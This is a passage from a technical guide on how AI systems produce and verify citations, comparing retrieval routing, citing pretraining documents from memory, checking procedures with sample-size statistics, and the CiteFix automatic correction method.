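In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model choose the route before any search. Their method, Pre-Route, gives the model the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short extract from its beginning. The model works through a checklist that includes whether the relevant information is probably in one place or scattered.

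When Qwen3-235B both chose the route and answered the questions, Pre-Route scored 3.47 out of 4 and sent 29.1% of questions to the full text, while Self-Route scored 3.39 and sent 41.1%. For some models, Self-Route did worse than always using retrieval. If ties count in favour of retrieval, Pre-Route made the better choice for 72% of questions, but always choosing retrieval would have been right for 66%.

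Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model that chooses the route at about a fifth of Self-Route's cost per decision. But no router of this kind can determine in advance whether the search will find the right passage.

The results for all three routers measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the citations are correct. A developer who wants citations from a router should number the sentences in each document once, before splitting it, so that a number such as 211 refers to the same sentence on both routes.

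### Citing training documents from memory

A third option is to train a model to cite documents it learned from, which requires neither a search nor supplied text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cite Pretrain*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, the web, scientific papers and a set of invented documents that no model had seen before.

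Each document's title serves as its identifier. The simplest method, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of the text during further training and relies on the model to make the connection. Active indexing adds practice in both directions:

- From source to fact: another model writes questions that name a document and ask about something in it, along with detailed answers.
- From fact to source: software groups related passages from several documents, and a model writes a question and an answer that cites their titles.

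This practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the size of the original collection. A second stage of training used a few thousand examples of questions with cited answers. When the finished model writes a citation, software allows only titles in the collection.

These are the citation precision scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Questions about | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
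| Wikipedia (ASQA) | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages (ELI5) | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers (SciQAG) | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents (RepliQA) | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The largest gain, 30.2 percentage points, was on scientific papers, where about two-thirds of the citations still didn't match the reference document. Some of those citations may have supported the answer anyway, because the test accepted only one document per question. Precision kept rising as the team added practice material, up to 16 times the size of the collection in one experiment.

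Even a correct citation of this kind names a whole document, so the reader still has to find the passage. It also doesn't show which document the model got the fact from, because the model learned to associate facts with titles and may have learned the same fact from several documents.

Huang and colleagues conclude that citations from memory complement retrieved ones, and their results on the invented documents show when this is true. Below, "fallback" means using retrieved passages unless the model judges them insufficient, and "joint" means always combining passages and memory.

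| Search quality | Memory only | Retrieval only | Fallback | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 31.9% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Poor | 31.9% | 19.8% | 32.9% | 36.1% |

These figures measure how often the answers were correct. Adding memory nearly doubled accuracy when the search was poor but made almost no difference when the search was good. With a good search, combining the two every time made the answers slightly worse.

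Retrieval needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question, so training could be worthwhile for a collection that is heavily used and rarely changes. But every new document requires more training, and training on the invented documents alone made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For now, training is more promising as a backup to search than as a replacement for it.

### Which conditions favour which approach

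| Condition | Favours supplying documents | Favours searching |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | Everything relevant fits in the context window | The collection is much larger than the window |
| Rate of change | The text is fixed and the user knows the version | New material arrives every day |
| Questions per document | Many questions about a few documents | A few questions about each of many documents |
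| Confidentiality | The provider may see the whole document | The sources are public, or the firm runs its own index |
| Who will check | Someone who has the files | Readers who can open public links |

If a collection fits in the model's context window, supplying all of it is usually safer for accuracy, as Hamilton and colleagues found with the machine manuals, though processing it repeatedly can be expensive without caching. If the collection is too large and an answer depends on exceptions and amendments, it is probably best to search for the relevant documents and supply them whole.

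#### A 300-page contract, questioned for a day

In *Claude Projects*, Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's comparison of 200,000 tokens to a 500-page book. At that rate, 300 pages would be about 120,000 tokens. A dense 300-page contract, with 500 words a page, would be closer to 200,000. Either fits easily in a million-token window.

The lawyer should supply the whole contract with its schedules and amendments, cache it, and ask all her questions about that copy. A search would save little and could miss an exception. She should confirm that the PDF contains extractable text, and convert it into one block per clause if she wants citations more precise than a page number. If her client won't let the contract leave the firm, she needs a model that runs on the firm's own computers. She can check every citation she plans to rely on, because she has the file.

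#### A news assistant

A news assistant has to search, because this morning's articles are in neither the model's training data nor a fixed set of files. Articles are short, so the assistant can load them whole, which gives the model any correction at the bottom as well as the paragraph that matched the question. Ten 800-word articles take about 11,000 tokens.

The publisher should search its own archive and licensed sources before the open web, and keep a copy of each article as the model read it. Anthropic's API returns the title of a search result with each citation, so including the publication time in the title shows readers how old the quotation is. Few readers will check the citations, so the publisher has to do most of the checking.

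### A checking procedure

Software can run the first three steps on every answer, and people can do the fourth on a sample.

1. Match the quotations by code. Software looks for each quotation in the stored copy of the source, ignoring spacing and line breaks. This catches invented and altered quotations. It doesn't catch a genuine quotation that fails to support the claim, or an error in extracting text from the file, because the stored copy has the same error.
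2. Confirm that the links open. This catches dead links and most invented addresses, which the model can then replace. A working link may still lead to the wrong page.
3. Run an entailment check on each claim, with all its cited passages together. This catches many claims that go further than their sources. It also makes mistakes, passes false claims from false sources, and can't tell whether the model used the passage or its memory.
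4. Have a person read a random sample, with the text around each cited passage. This can catch misleading extracts, unsuitable sources and mistakes by the entailment check. It won't find individual failures outside the sample, and a person who opens only the cited sources may not notice that a relevant one is missing.

The sample should come from the answers users see, after the automatic steps. The readers shouldn't see the software's verdicts, which could influence theirs. They should also read some statements without citations, because a sample of citations can't show how many claims have none.

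#### How many citations to read

Suppose a person reads 100 citations and finds five that don't support their claims. The best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but a different sample would probably have given a different number. The 95% interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

- At a true rate of 11.3%, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time.
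- At a true rate of 1.6%, it would contain five or more failures only 2.5% of the time.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Reading four times as many citations roughly halves the width of this range, so 20 failures in 400 would give about 3% to 8%.

A sample with no failures doesn't mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

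p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of citations read. With 100 citations and no failures, the limit is about 3%.

This arithmetic assumes the citations are independent. Failures tend to cluster in certain answers, so ten citations from each of ten answers provide less information than 100 drawn at random from thousands of answers. The result applies only to the system tested, so a new model or prompt requires a new sample.

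### Correcting citations automatically

Some failed citations are easy to repair because the right passage is already among the search results. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) examined a retrieval system they were developing at Amazon. For one model, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the citation were in another retrieved document, which the model should have cited instead.

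CiteFix splits an answer into statements, using the citations as dividers, and scores every retrieved document against each statement. It then replaces the original citations with the same number of best-matching documents. The team proposed six ways of scoring the match and fully tested five. One of the best counts the words that a statement and a document share, then adds a little weight for the document's relevance to the question:

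score = 0.8 × word match + 0.2 × relevance

This took about 0.015 seconds per statement. The other method, a small language model trained for the task, took 0.39 seconds. Asking a large model to choose the citation took 1.59 seconds and helped much less.

Maheshwari and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.46% in an overall score that counts a question as a success only if the answer is relevant, supported and complete. The cheapest commercial model they tested scored higher with correction than a model that cost 12 times as much did without it.

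The test had only 50 questions, and checking them took two people two and a half days for each method. Most of the published percentages fit a baseline of 38 successes, which would make the gain about six questions. If six questions improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time, compared with 7% if seven improved and one got worse.

Correction can also do harm. The word-matching method lowered the score of the model that originally cited best, apparently by about four questions. CiteFix also keeps the number of citations the same, so an invented statement still gets a citation, now to the document that resembles it most. The entailment check should therefore come after the correction.
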